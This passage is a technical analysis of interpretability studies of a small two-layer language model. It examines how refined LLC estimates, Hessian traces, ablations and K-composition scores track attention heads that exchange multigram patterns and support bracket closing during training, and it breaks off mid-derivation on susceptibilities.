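where each text has $K$ tokens, $P^{M}_{i,k}$ holds the one-layer model's probabilities for what follows the first $k$ tokens of text $i$, and $P^{w}_{i,k}$ holds the two-layer model's. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front, evidently a slip, since it would reward disagreement.)

Wang and colleagues chose the KL form for computational reasons, although drawing tokens from $M$ and computing the ordinary loss on them would be a more literal way to use $M$ as a source of data. The choice is harmless because, on average, the two losses differ only by the entropy of $M$'s predictions, which doesn't depend on the two-layer model's weights. The LLC estimator takes the difference between losses at different weights, so this constant cancels.

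More importantly, the loss treats the one-layer model $M$ as perfect. Suppose that $M$ gives "mind" and "bay" a probability of one half each after "keep … in". A two-layer model that gives 0.9 to "mind" and 0.1 to "bay" predicts better, but it incurs a penalty of 0.51 nats for disagreeing with $M$. A two-layer model can reach the minimum loss of zero by copying the one-layer model's weights into its first layer and outputting zero from its second.

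The one-layer model is therefore an imperfect reference for simple patterns. It includes crude copying from the context and the mistakes that Elhage and colleagues found in one-layer models, such as raising the probability of "keep … in bay" along with that of "keep … in mind". It leaves out any simple pattern it lacked the capacity to learn. Its big advantage is that nobody has to write the patterns down. Research on larger models instead uses tables of n-gram frequencies, which make the patterns explicit.

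Wang and colleagues first checked the idea on the whole two-layer model, comparing it with a trained zero-layer model, which can do little beyond bigrams, and with the one-layer model. They tracked both the distance to each reference model and the LLC on the resulting loss. The comparison with the zero-layer model revealed LM1, the bigram stage, and the comparison with the one-layer model revealed LM2, when the model learns multigrams. So the two-layer model does behave like shallower models for periods of its training, in the expected order. This agrees with the bigram and n-gram scores reported by Hoogland and colleagues, and it makes the one-layer model a reasonable stand-in for what the two-layer model has learned by the end of LM2.

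### First-layer and second-layer heads part ways

For single heads, the refined LLC on the one-layer model's predictions starts out close to the refined LLC on ordinary text. This is to be expected because, while the two-layer model is still learning bigrams and common n-grams, nearly everything that improves its predictions of ordinary text also brings them closer to the one-layer model's.

The two sets of curves begin to separate around LM3. Measured against the one-layer model, the curves for the first-layer multigram heads start to fall, while those for the second-layer heads rise. The second-layer multigram curves start to fall only in LM5, and by much less. Wang and colleagues interpret the gap between the two sets as a relative loss, across all the heads, of information about the multigrams a one-layer model can predict.

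The largest relative falls occur in the previous-token heads, the current-token head, the induction heads and the first-layer multigram heads. Most of these falls seemed easy to explain, because the heads help predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but do other things by the end of training, so their weights should matter less for simple multigrams.

The first-layer multigram heads did not fit this account. Ablating them mainly harms multigram prediction, both early and late in training, so Wang and colleagues had no reason to expect them to fall with the heads that had changed roles. They hypothesized that the multigram heads had begun to coordinate with second-layer heads on more complex multigrams, and that this displaced some of the simpler ones. A head could then still count as a multigram head by the ablation test while helping to predict different multigrams.

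It is unclear whether a falling curve shows that a head has lost anything, even though the explanation is appealing and the hypothesis that a second layer would have this effect came before the measurement.

### When the model outgrows its reference

The LLC assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. For ordinary text, this is already doubtful in the middle of training. For the one-layer reference, it becomes more doubtful as training goes on, because the two-layer model improves by making predictions that the one-layer model wouldn't make. The KL loss counts each of these improvements as an error, so the weights move away from its minimum, and training doesn't bring them back.

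This measurement can go wrong for an induction head. Weakening the head makes the model worse on ordinary text but may lower the KL loss, because a two-layer model without induction more closely resembles a one-layer model. When the sampler perturbs the head's weights, it can then find weights with a lower loss than the starting weights, which lowers the estimate.

One weight is enough to see the size of the effect. Let the checkpoint be at $w^*=0$ and let the KL loss be

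$$\ell'(w)=10\,(w-m)^2,$$

which has a curvature (second derivative) of 20 everywhere and its minimum at $m$. With $n\beta=30$ and a localisation strength of 200, the average over the sampling distribution can be worked out exactly, and the estimator returns

$$\hat\lambda=0.375-281.25\,m^2.$$

If the checkpoint is at the minimum ($m=0$), the estimate is 0.375, which is below the exact LLC of 1/2 because of the tether. If the minimum is 0.03 away, the estimate falls by two thirds, to 0.122, although the loss has the same shape and constrains the weight just as tightly. The estimate is negative once the minimum is more than about 0.037 away.

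A shift of 0.03 in this weight is smaller than the spread of about 0.035 that the sampler's random steps alone produce. It also has little effect on predictions, since the loss at the checkpoint is only 0.009 nats above its minimum. The estimator is so sensitive because it multiplies differences in loss by 30. In a quadratic loss like this one, the estimate can fall by up to 30 times the reduction in loss available to the sampler. If the sampler could lower the loss by 0.1 nats just by moving a single head, that head's estimate could fall by as much as 3.

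Raising the localisation strength doesn't solve the problem in this example. At a strength of 2,000, the estimate would be 0.115 at the minimum and 0.005 with the minimum 0.03 away, a larger proportional fall than before. Lowering $n\beta$ to 10 at the original strength works better, giving 0.25 and 0.18. Repeating the one-layer comparison at a lower $n\beta$ would therefore be a useful check. If the estimate for the first-layer multigram heads then fell much less, a moved minimum would be a likely cause of the original fall.

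A first-layer multigram head could keep every simple pattern it has learned and also begin to supply information to a second-layer head. This new role would move the model's predictions away from those of the one-layer model. Disturbing the head could then undo some of that difference, so the estimate for the head would fall. Displacement would also lower the estimate, so a falling curve alone can't show whether a head has lost simple patterns or only added complex ones.

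Comparing each curve with the one for ordinary text doesn't remove the difficulty, because training keeps pushing the weights towards a lower loss on ordinary text but not towards the one-layer model. The success on code doesn't remove it either, because the model presumably keeps improving at code throughout training, whereas it moves away from its one-layer reference. The timing adds to the difficulty, since the curves separate around LM3, when the two-layer model's behaviour begins to differ from a one-layer model's.

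The objection doesn't fully explain the results, though, because in the example a moved minimum can only lower the estimate. It would not by itself make the second-layer heads' estimates rise while the first-layer heads' estimates fall. The rise is therefore better evidence than the fall. The second-layer heads' weights were probably coming to matter more for the one-layer model's predictions. The cause needn't have been new patterns in those heads, since a change elsewhere in the network can alter a head's refined LLC, but its effect would have had to outweigh any effect of the moved minimum.

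### How far the estimate can be defended

Hoogland and colleagues speculate that when the weights are not at a minimum, the sampler in effect measures a different loss, one for which the current weights are at a critical point. Chen and Murfet (2025) turn part of this idea into a theorem in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*.

They split the statistics of a language into components called modes, ordered by strength. In the simplest case, a mode is a single bigram whose tokens occur only together, and its strength is the square root of its probability. Dropping the weakest modes gives a simplified language. If switching from the real language to the simplified one barely changes the model's predictions and gradients, LLC estimates for the two must be close. A model that hasn't begun to learn rare patterns might then be near a minimum for the simplified language, even though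 it is far from one for the real language.

In the case of a constant step size, and leaving out terms that vanish with enough data, their bound on the difference between the two estimates is

$$\frac{n\beta\,Q A}{\gamma/(n\beta)-M_1}+2n\beta B.$$

$A$ and $B$ limit how strongly the gradient and the loss respond to the dropped modes, $Q$ limits the size of the gradient, $M_1$ limits the curvature, and $\gamma$ is the localisation strength. The proof needs $M_1$ to be less than $\gamma/(n\beta)$. At the settings for single heads, this limit is $200/30$, or about 6.7, so even the one-weight example, with a curvature of 20, falls outside the theorem. For the whole two-layer model, Wang and colleagues found curvatures of up to about 5,000 in some directions. A single head may have much lower curvatures, but 5,000 is so far above the limit that a head could well exceed it too.

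A more basic mismatch is that Chen and Murfet's theorem concerns patterns that the model has not yet learned and can't readily learn, so its predictions hardly depend on them. Once a model has outgrown its one-layer reference, the difference between the reference and real text consists largely of things the model has learned, and its predictions depend on them strongly. The theorem may help explain why the ordinary LLC curves look sensible, but it gives little reason to trust the one-layer comparison.

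Wang and colleagues' weaker claim, which covers only the order of the heads, avoids some of these problems and has some support on ordinary text. By the end of training, the order of the heads by refined LLC is very close to their order by ablation with randomly chosen text, and similar to their order by Hessian trace.

The order of heads is less reliable on the KL loss, because some heads may be further from their minimum than others. The weight from the example has a curvature of 20. A second weight, with a curvature of 5 and exactly at its minimum, has an estimate of 0.21. The first weight's estimate would be 0.375 if it were also at its minimum, but it is 0.12 because its minimum is 0.03 away. The sampler's estimates therefore place the first weight below the second instead of above it, even though neither loss has changed shape.

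Heads' refined LLCs also rise and then fall on ordinary text, where a moved reference can't cause the fall. In the three further training runs, the multigram heads' refined LLCs always began to fall after LM2, even when the LLC of the whole model did not. This suggests that the multigram heads become simpler in some respect, but it doesn't show that the simple multigrams are what they lose.

The best reply is an ablation experiment, which doesn't rely on the LLC. Wang and colleagues ablated the same heads at steps 8,500 and 50,000 and found that some simple multigrams had moved from one head to another. This supports displacement, whatever caused the LLC estimates to fall. The one-layer comparison then seems most useful for choosing which heads to examine and when, and it did help identify a group of heads that nobody had suspected.

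### Hessian traces and ablation scores

Two other measures can be computed for one head at every checkpoint, and neither depends on a sampler. One is the Hessian trace, the total curvature of the loss, taken here over a single head's weights. Computing every entry of the Hessian $H$ would be expensive, but random vectors $z$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ give an estimate of the trace:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\mathbb{E}\big[z^{T}Hz\big].$$

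Wang and colleagues used 50 such vectors and 100 samples of text. They found the trace easier to set up than the LLC, because changing these numbers mainly affected the noise.

In the one-layer comparison, the trace would have the advantage of depending less on where the minimum is. In the one-weight example, it is 20 whether the minimum is at the checkpoint or 0.03 away. Real losses are not exactly quadratic, so a moving minimum could still affect the trace, but the trace wouldn't have the same built-in downward bias. Wang and colleagues show traces for ordinary text and for code. A natural next test would be to measure the trace for each head on the KL loss.

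On ordinary text, the traces partly support the refined LLC results. The traces of the first-layer multigram heads all peak around the end of LM2 or LM3, close to when their scores against the one-layer model start to fall. The current-token head is distinguishable by the size of its trace. The second-layer traces separate the heads less clearly, and one of the two induction heads could be mistaken for a multigram head. On code, the traces were too noisy to interpret. The trace for the whole model does not show the boundary between LM2 and LM3, and it keeps rising after LM4, when the LLC has mostly levelled off.

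Wang and colleagues tried two related measures on the whole model only. The trace of the Fisher information matrix, which is the Hessian trace on text that the model itself generates, had much the same shape but was noisier. The rank of the Hessian should in theory be more relevant, since half the rank is a lower bound on the LLC. But computing it requires deciding how small an eigenvalue must be to count as zero, and two ways of deciding gave different curves. Wang and colleagues regard the rank result as inconclusive.

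The LLC estimate measures how much the loss rises when a head's weights change slightly, while the ablation score measures how much it rises when the head's output is removed. A head could need very exact weights and still contribute little overall, or it could contribute a lot even if its weights can change without raising the loss much.

The two measures often agree, but each distinguishes some heads more clearly than the other does. The ablation scores of both previous-token heads and induction head 1:7 rise during LM4. Induction head 1:6 and the current-token head are easier to recognise from their refined LLCs. Head 0:0 stands out more in its ablation scores, which are much higher than those of the other first-layer multigram heads for most of training and have a different shape. This fits other evidence that the head began by attending to spaces. Its refined LLC also differs from theirs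 during the first three stages, but shows more clearly that it ends up as a multigram head.

Ablation has two advantages over the refined LLC for studying displacement. It doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, so the score isn't distorted when the model outgrows a reference. It also gives a result for each token, whereas the refined LLC gives one number per head at each checkpoint. The tokens whose loss rises most when a head is ablated can show which multigrams the head was helping to predict.

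## How the multigram heads gave up and exchanged patterns

Ablating each head at step 8,500 (the end of LM3) and again at step 50,000 (the end of training) showed that simple multigrams moved between heads. Head 0:7 changed the most, going from completing words to helping the model close brackets.

### Assigning patterns to heads

At both checkpoints, Wang and colleagues listed the 1,000 tokens, from 100,000 samples of text, whose loss rose most without the head. They had counted multigrams from the same kind of list. A full sample has 1,024 tokens, so the list includes only about one token in 100,000. For each listed token, they also recorded which token the head attended to most when the model predicted it.

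A program then sorted the 1,000 tokens into four kinds of pattern. It tried the kinds in this order and stopped at the first that fitted:

1. An induction pattern repeats a sequence from earlier in the text, and the head attends most to a token that the induction circuit would use.
2. A bracket pattern closes something that an earlier token opened, with everything in between properly nested. Quotation marks, Markdown asterisks and paired words such as "neither … nor" all count as brackets.
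3. A skip n-gram matches an entry on a prepared list, such as "prevent … from".
4. An n-gram is a run of tokens that starts at the most-attended token, ends with the predicted one, and turns up for at least two of the tokens under study.

A head's label comes from its most common kind of pattern, even if that kind covers only a small share of its tokens. Heads 1:5 and 0:7 are both labeled bracket heads, though the program found bracket patterns in 98% of the tokens for 1:5 and only 23.4% for 0:7. Wang and colleagues therefore also read the lists themselves. Many of the unexplained tokens for 0:7 were quotation marks that the program had misclassified, or things that resemble brackets, such as text in capitals with several spaces on either side. Most of the others seemed to be skip n-grams.

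The rule for n-grams depends on where the head attends, so if its attention shifts, the program may find different n-grams for it, or none, even though the head still affects the same predictions. The individual words and phrases on the lists are therefore better evidence of a change than the share of each kind of pattern.

### "Years ago", "Fitzgerald" and "more than"

At step 8,500, head 0:0 seemed to be responsible for "ago" at the end of a time span, as in "years ago" or "one year ago", and head 1:0 had no apparent involvement. By the end of training, 1:0 had taken over these phrases, and the only "ago" still listed for 0:0 was the one that completes a word, as in "Santiago" or "archipelago".

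This division makes some sense. To complete "Santiago", a head only has to recognise the preceding pieces of one word, while the time spans vary in both number and unit. Head 1:0 also came to specialise in numbers, prices and hyphenated phrases such as "year-ago". But nobody has shown that the time spans moved because they suit a second-layer head better.

At step 8,500, head 0:7 was completing trigrams inside words, including "Fitzgerald", "transient", "transactions" and "transformation". None of these trigrams was among its most affected tokens at the end of training. Wang and colleagues do not report which head, if any, took them over.

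They do report which head took over another of 0:7's patterns. The model's small vocabulary splits "than" into "th" and "an", so after "more … th" the model has to predict "an". Head 0:7 helped with this at step 8,500, and 1:1 later took over. The pattern is similar to a bracket pattern, since "more" opens a comparison that "than" continues. If one thinks of heads as dividing up the work by topic, it is a little surprising that 0:7 gave this pattern up while becoming more involved with brackets in general.

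Head 0:0's attention pattern also changed. At step 8,500 it tended to spread its attention over all the single spaces in the preceding text. By the end of training it had largely stopped doing this and was an ordinary multigram head that favored phrases built around prepositions, such as "Chamber of Commerce" and "plenty of room". Wang and colleagues don't know what the attention to spaces was for.

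*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same model, may provide context. The researchers changed the model's weights slightly and measured how the loss on individual tokens varied with the overall loss, one head at a time. They plotted tokens with similar results close together. By about the end of LM3, many spaces that follow other spaces had formed their own cluster. At the end of training, this cluster was ordered roughly by the number of preceding spaces.

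This suggests that the model learns to count spaces, possibly with many heads at once, though *Embryology of a Language Model* does not fully explain how. The structure remained at the end of training, after 0:0 had mostly stopped attending to spaces. If 0:0 was helping to count spaces at step 8,500, other heads must have been able to count them without it later. Neither study tested whether 0:0's attention to spaces was connected to this structure.

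### Why nested brackets might need two layers

By the end of training, ablating 0:7 harmed much the same predictions as ablating 1:5, the head that closes parentheses, quotation marks and other symbols. But 1:5 attends mainly to the opening symbol, while 0:7 spreads its attention more widely. Since 0:7 had not been involved with brackets at step 8,500, Wang and colleagues suspected that it had begun to supply information to 1:5.

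To see what 1:5 might need, consider a text that begins

> The house (which my aunt (a painter) built

One parenthesis is still open. A head that only detects opening parentheses will find two. Nothing at the second one's position can show that it is later closed, because a language model processes each position using only the text up to that point. That information has to come from the closing parenthesis or a later position.

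A hand-built example in *The Transformer Cookbook* solves a similar problem, matching brackets nested at most two deep, in two rounds. The first round marks every opening bracket that has a closing one right next to it. The second round skips the marked brackets and looks for neighbours again, which matches the outer pairs. Wang and colleagues' model could not use exactly this method, since the first round lets an opening bracket attend to later tokens. But the example shows that depth helps because the second round needs the results of the first.

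A model can also learn to divide up the work in this way. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes how a transformer whose weights are mostly zero closes a quoted string. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A much later attention head needs both neurons' outputs to close the string. It uses the first as a key, to find the mark, and the second as a value, to copy the mark's type.

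Head 0:7 might play a similar role, for example by passing on some measure of how many brackets are open. Its wide attention would suit that, but this is a guess. Wang and colleagues didn't work out what 0:7 writes, or whether the model uses anything like the known algorithms for nested brackets.

### The bracket test

They did test whether 1:5 depends on the first layer. They made a synthetic set of sentences with parentheses, some nested and some not, and measured the loss at checkpoints throughout training under three conditions:

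- the intact model
- the model with 1:5 ablated
- the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated only as far as 1:5 is concerned

The third condition uses path patching, so the first-layer heads can still affect the prediction directly or through any other second-layer head.

Ablating 1:5 raised the loss sharply. Cutting 1:5 off from the first-layer multigram heads also raised the loss on nested parentheses, and this effect appeared around when the comparison with a one-layer model had suggested those heads were changing. The same cut raised the loss somewhat on unnested parentheses during LM4, but its effect there was small by the end of LM5.

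The unnested sentences serve as a control. Replacing the output of several heads with averages gives 1:5 an input unlike any it received in training, which alone might make it fail. It would then probably fail on simple parentheses too, but at the end of training it mostly doesn't. The control is less reassuring for LM4, when 1:5 seems to have relied on the first layer for both kinds of sentence. Perhaps 1:5 first learned to use the first layer's output generally and only later handled the easy cases without it, or perhaps it was more easily disrupted by unfamiliar inputs at that point.

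Even at the end of training, the test doesn't show that 0:7 is the head that matters, because it removes the input from all five first-layer multigram heads (0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 and 0:7) at once. Repeating it with 0:7 alone would settle that. Nested sentences are also harder, so any disturbance might hurt them more. Removing the same number of other first-layer inputs would show how much harm any disturbance does.

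It would also help to know what the model predicts instead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) studied how a later language model closes an angle bracket after "< u , v". The intact model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547, and ablating two small parts of its weights cut this to 0.046. Much of the lost probability went to other closing symbols, such as a round parenthesis. The ablation apparently removed information about which kind of bracket was open, but not the information that something was open.

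*Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) reports that one attention head in the code model CodeLlama promotes two closing parentheses even when the code needs three or four. Without its first-layer support, head 1:5 might miscount brackets in a similar way, or it might fail to detect an open bracket at all. A rise in loss is compatible with either failure.

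### The K-composition scores turn upwards

The weights provide separate evidence that the two layers began to work together. K-composition scores between each first-layer multigram head and the second-layer multigram heads fell during LM2, then began to rise again in LM4. Meanwhile, the first-layer heads' scores with the induction heads began to fall.

Each first-layer head's scores with the different second-layer multigram heads rose and fell almost together. Wang and colleagues interpret this as coordination and call the arrangement the multigram circuit. But the cause may be simpler. If a first-layer head starts writing to directions that all the second-layer multigram heads already read, its scores with all of them will rise together without any change in the second layer.

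The scores also cover more than brackets. Of the six second-layer multigram heads, only 1:5 and 1:3 specialise in bracket patterns, though 1:3 mostly handles paired words such as "neither … nor". The scores therefore suggest that the two layers became more connected in general, while the path-patching result covers only one second-layer head and one task. Nobody has shown that the other second-layer multigram heads depend on the first layer in the same way.

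Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Structural Inference* and found partial support for the bracket heads. They looked for groups of heads that respond alike to the same tokens, using the same kind of measurement as the study of spaces. In each layer, the third-strongest pattern of variation involved closing brackets, and the heads that stood out included 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5.

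This pattern was weak, accounting for 0.73% of the variance in the first layer and 0.11% in the second. It also included head 1:4, whose role was unclear. Baker and colleagues say this pattern matches the bracket heads less clearly than the second pattern matches the induction circuit. Because they analysed each layer separately, the result supports the idea that these heads are all involved with brackets, but not that 0:7 supplies information to 1:5.

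### Lost, moved or crowded out

When "Fitzgerald" disappears from the list for 0:7, the model as a whole may have become worse at completing it, or another head may have taken it over. Or 0:7 may still contribute as much as before, and the word may have dropped off the list because predictions of other tokens now worsen more.

The last possibility arises because the list holds a fixed number of tokens. Suppose that ablating 0:7 at step 8,500 raises the loss on the end of "Fitzgerald" by 3 nats, and that a rise of 2 is enough to make the list. Later, 0:7 becomes important for brackets, and ablating it raises the loss on a thousand bracket tokens by more than 4 nats each. "Fitzgerald" then drops off the list, even though ablating 0:7 still raises its loss by 3 nats.

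Measuring the same passages at both checkpoints would separate the three readings:

| Reading | Whole model's loss on the pattern | Harm from ablating the original head | Harm from ablating another head |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lost the pattern | Rises | Falls | Doesn't rise |
| The pattern moved | Stays level or falls | Falls | Rises for the new head |
| Other tokens crowded it out | Stays level or falls | Stays level | Doesn't rise |

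For "years ago", the lists alone are fairly good evidence of a move. Head 1:0 had no apparent role in the phrase at step 8,500 but a clear one at the end of training, which neither loss nor crowding out would explain. Crowding out also seems unlikely for head 0:0. Ablating that head did less harm on average by the end of training, so there is no obvious reason for the cut-off to have risen.

It is still possible that 0:0 kept the pattern and 1:0 merely duplicated it. For example, if the model is choosing between "ago" and one other token with a logit of 0, and 0:0 adds 3 to the logit of "ago", then ablating 0:0 raises the loss by 0.64. If 1:0 later adds another 4, ablating 0:0 raises the loss by only 0.02, even though 0:0 still adds 3.

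But in that case ablating 1:0 wouldn't do much harm either. The loss would rise by only 0.05, because 0:0 would still be there to predict "ago". If 0:0 had stopped contributing, ablating 1:0 would raise the loss by 0.67. Since the time spans do appear among the tokens that suffer most without 1:0, head 0:0 probably did give up much of its contribution. (The rest of the network also changed in the meantime, so this isn't certain.)

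Head 0:7 apparently became a supporting head for 1:5, but 0:0 doesn't seem to have done the same for 1:0 on "years ago". Ablating a first-layer head also removes whatever it supplies to the second layer, so if 1:0 relied heavily on 0:0 for this phrase, the phrase should have stayed on the list for 0:0. Brackets do appear on the lists for both 0:7 and 1:5, which suggests that those two heads cooperate. "Ago" seems to have been handed over instead, and the multigram circuit doesn't by itself explain why.

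The "more … than" pattern also has a named successor, so a move is again the most natural reading, though Wang and colleagues give less detail about it. The evidence that "Fitzgerald" and the other trigrams moved is much weaker, because they have no known successor and 0:7 took on the sort of new work that could push them down the list. All three readings remain possible.

Nobody seems to have measured the whole model's loss on these patterns. The closest measure that Wang and colleagues report is the distance between the whole model's predictions and the one-layer model's, averaged over all text. The n-gram score that Hoogland and colleagues used is closer, since it includes the whole model's loss on a list of common n-grams. Computing that loss at every checkpoint for the trigrams that left head 0:7 would take little compute.

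In their summary, Wang and colleagues write that the first-layer heads begin "forgetting some simple multigrams". This reasonably describes the heads, at least for "ago", but there is no evidence that the model forgot anything. Hoogland was more cautious in an interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024). He described the loss of information from the first layer as a heuristic reading of the refined LLC, and said that the team had verified migration "in a handful of cases" and still didn't fully understand the model.

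It is also hard to say how common such moves are. Wang and colleagues describe a few examples but give no count of all the patterns that changed heads, and they refer readers to a public repository for their full analyses and token lists. Their paper gives refined LLC curves for the three additional training runs, but no pattern comparison or bracket test. The two follow-up studies come from the same research group, Timaeus, and mainly examine the same training run. No one seems to have published an independent replication of the pattern moves or the bracket test.

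A replication would have to look for the same kind of change rather than the same heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* compared four training runs and found a strikingly similar overall organisation, but the heads that did each job varied. In another run, "years ago" might start in a different head, or be in the second layer from the beginning.

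## The changing roles of previous-token and current-token heads

Three first-layer heads are labelled by the positions they attend to. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are previous-token heads, and 0:5 is a current-token head. Wang and colleagues based these labels on behaviour at the end of training, so a head whose curve is labelled "previous-token head" may have attended to quite different positions at step 2,000.

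The heads' labels can also obscure how their roles change. Previous-token heads attend more strongly to the previous token as training progresses, but their early role in handling n-grams seems to be temporary. The current-token head is harder to describe because its importance rises and then falls.

The table combines measurements by Wang and colleagues and Hoogland and colleagues. "Cost" means the rise in loss when the head is absent.

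| Stage | Previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 | Current-token head 0:5 |
|---|---|---|
| LM2 (900–6,500) | Begin to compose with the future induction heads | Cost starts to rise near the end |
| LM3 (6,500–8,500) | Attention to the previous token rises; n-gram work continues | Cost keeps rising |
| LM4 (8,500–17,000) | Attention keeps rising, and so does the cost | Cost peaks; composition with second-layer multigram heads jumps near the end |
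| LM5 (17,000–50,000) | Part of the induction circuit | Cost falls; composition drops early |

### From n-grams to induction

At step 8,500, heads 0:1 and 0:4 both looked like simple n-gram heads. Wang and colleagues give no examples of n-grams for these two heads. The n-grams they name, such as "Fitzgerald", come from head 0:7.

By the end of training, these two heads appeared to support induction instead, judging by the tokens whose predictions worsened most without them. Head 0:1 mattered especially for proper nouns, and 0:4 for dates and runs of spaces. Induction helps with names because a name like "Dursley" that appears once in a text will probably appear again. Ablating a previous-token head removes the record that the induction heads search for when the name comes back.

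The automatic labels need some care here. The program looks at where a head attends when the model makes its prediction. But a previous-token head does its work for the induction circuit earlier in the text, at the first B of A B … A, so its attention at the second A reveals little about how it contributed. (The written rule is also puzzling. For a previous-token head, it requires attention to the second A, which is the current token and not the previous one.)

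During LM4, ablating either head becomes more harmful to the model's predictions, as expected once the induction heads depend on them. This weakens the evidence that the two heads stopped handling their n-grams, because tokens that depend on induction may simply have displaced the n-grams from the list. This is a bigger concern here than for head 0:0, because ablating that head had become less harmful by the end of training.

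### What changed inside the previous-token heads

A head's role can change when it attends to different positions, when it writes different information, or when a component in the next layer starts using its output. For heads 0:1 and 0:4, the change in attention is the best documented, because their previous-token scores on random tokens rose throughout LM3 and LM4.

There is also good evidence that the induction heads start to read these heads' output. According to *Embryology of a Language Model*, the K-composition between the two groups rises gradually from about step 2,000, long before induction is measurable, and rises faster from around step 8,500. The Hessian traces of heads 0:1 and 0:4 are consistent with this, since they plateau until the composition scores peak, although Wang and colleagues warn that these plateaus are noisy.

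A rising K-composition score doesn't reveal which of the two heads moved. Suppose that the earlier head writes to a single direction $a$ and the later head's keys read from a single direction $b$. The score is then

$$\frac{|a\cdot b|}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign. If the angle shrinks from 80 to 40 degrees, the score rises from 0.17 to 0.77. This happens whether the earlier head has changed what it writes or the later head has changed what it reads.

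So did the output of the previous-token heads change as well? The weights could answer this fairly directly. Leaving out normalisation, a first-layer head that attends to token $a$ changes the logit of token $c$ by an amount proportional to

$$\left(W_UW_{OV}W_E\right)_{c,a}.$$

If a previous-token head once helped to complete "Chamber of Commerce", the entry for "Chamber" and "Commerce" should be high at step 8,500. If the head later stopped doing this, the entry should be much lower at step 50,000. Comparing the tables at the two checkpoints would need no ablation, and it couldn't miss an entry because others had pushed it off a fixed-length list.

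Until someone makes that comparison, a change in output is only a likely guess, since n-gram prediction and induction call for different outputs.

### The rise and fall of head 0:5

By the end of training, head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token. Wang and colleagues do not trace this attention through earlier checkpoints, so it is unclear when 0:5 became a current-token head.

The damage from ablating head 0:5 is better documented. It starts to rise towards the end of LM2, peaks during LM4 and then falls. This pattern is clearest when ablation replaces the head's output with its output on other text. That would make sense if 0:5 passes on the identity of the current token, because later heads would then receive the identity of a wrong token.

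This is only weak evidence, because random replacement usually raises the loss more than replacement with the average does. If the loss grows with the squared error in a head's output, and that output has variance $\sigma^2$, replacing it with its average gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$, while replacing it with an independent sample gives $2\sigma^2$.

Head 0:5's K-composition with the second-layer multigram heads jumped towards the end of LM4, then dropped just as sharply early in LM5. Ablating the head began to hurt performance more thousands of steps before the jump, so something other than the multigram heads reading from it must have made it important at first.

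The jump need not mean that 0:5 was supplying more information, either. The K-composition score depends on the relative strength of the directions a head writes to, not on the total. Suppose that a head writes with strength 3 in one direction and strength 1 in another, and a later head reads only the weaker one. The score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2}}\approx0.32.$$

If the stronger output now shrinks from 3 to 0.5, the score rises to

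$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.5^2+1^2}}\approx0.89,$$

although the later head receives exactly what it did before. A head that is losing part of its output can therefore look as if it were forming a new connection.

Head 0:5 did change at about the time of the jump, since the plateau in its Hessian trace ends around then. But Wang and colleagues write that they do not yet fully understand the head's role. The tokens it affects suggest that it helps with several n-grams and perhaps with closing brackets, even though it doesn't attend to the opening bracket.

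### What a head could add at its own position

An attention head could be useful even if it moves no information between positions. The following explanations of why are conjecture.

If a first-layer head gives all its attention to its own position, it applies a fixed matrix to the current token's embedding $x_i$. Leaving out normalisation, the current token's contribution to the residual stream changes from

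$$x_i\qquad\text{to}\qquad (I+W_{OV})\,x_i.$$

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so the other first-layer heads still read $x_i$. The second layer and the unembedding read the version altered by the current-token head. This head therefore lets the model use one representation of a token in the first layer and another in everything after it, instead of having to use the same embedding throughout.

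This could improve bigram predictions, since the direct path becomes $W_U(I+W_{OV})W_E$, but that probably doesn't explain why ablating 0:5 became more harmful. The model came closest to bigram prediction at around step 900, long before the harm from ablation began to increase.

Induction fits the timing better. At the second A, an induction head has to match its query against the record of A that a previous-token head left at B. These are two representations of the same token, possibly in different subspaces, and a current-token head could help to translate between them. Write $C$ for the current-token head's $W_{OV}$ and $P$ for the previous-token head's. The part of the match that comes from A is then

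$$x_A^T(I+C)^TW_{QK}Px_A
=x_A^TW_{QK}Px_A+x_A^TC^TW_{QK}Px_A.$$

The last term is the current-token head's contribution. An induction head can learn to match the two representations without this term by adjusting $W_{QK}$, but the term might help while the induction head is still forming. If so, the current-token head would matter most during LM4 and less afterwards, and the effect of ablating it roughly follows this pattern.

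If this is right, the connection should appear in Q-composition, but the published composition curves for 0:5 show K-composition instead.

The head might also provide information to the multigram heads, for example by marking different kinds of closing bracket in the same way. Or it might remove part of the embedding by writing its negative, so that the second layer no longer receives that part. Path patching from 0:5 into the induction heads, and separately into the multigram heads, would help distinguish these possibilities, especially if repeated at checkpoints before and after step 17,000.

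### Susceptibilities

The two follow-up studies of this model compare heads by their susceptibilities. A susceptibility estimates how a component would respond if the data changed slightly. Computing it requires no retraining, because the sampler that estimates the LLC already provides the necessary information.

Baker and colleagues start by mixing a small amount of other data $q'$ into the training data $q$:

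$$q_h=(1-h)q+hq'.$$

For a head $C$, let $\phi_C(w)$ be the rise in the ordinary loss $L$ when only that head's weights move away from the checkpoint. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ changes as $h$ increases from zero:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}
=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;L'-L\big],$$

where $L'$ is the loss on the other data, and the covariance is over weights sampled around the checkpoint. The second expression is what makes the method practical. If disturbances to a head that raise the ordinary loss tend to raise the loss on the other data even more, the susceptibility is negative.

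The "other data" can be as small as one token $y$ after one context $x$. This gives the per-token susceptibility,

$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big],$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head "expresses" the token, meaning that it helps to predict it. They interpret a positive value as a sign that the head "suppresses" the token.

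A model with one weight shows why the word "suppresses" may be too strong. Let the ordinary loss be $w^2$ and the loss on one token be $aw^2$, and let the samples of $w$ follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Then

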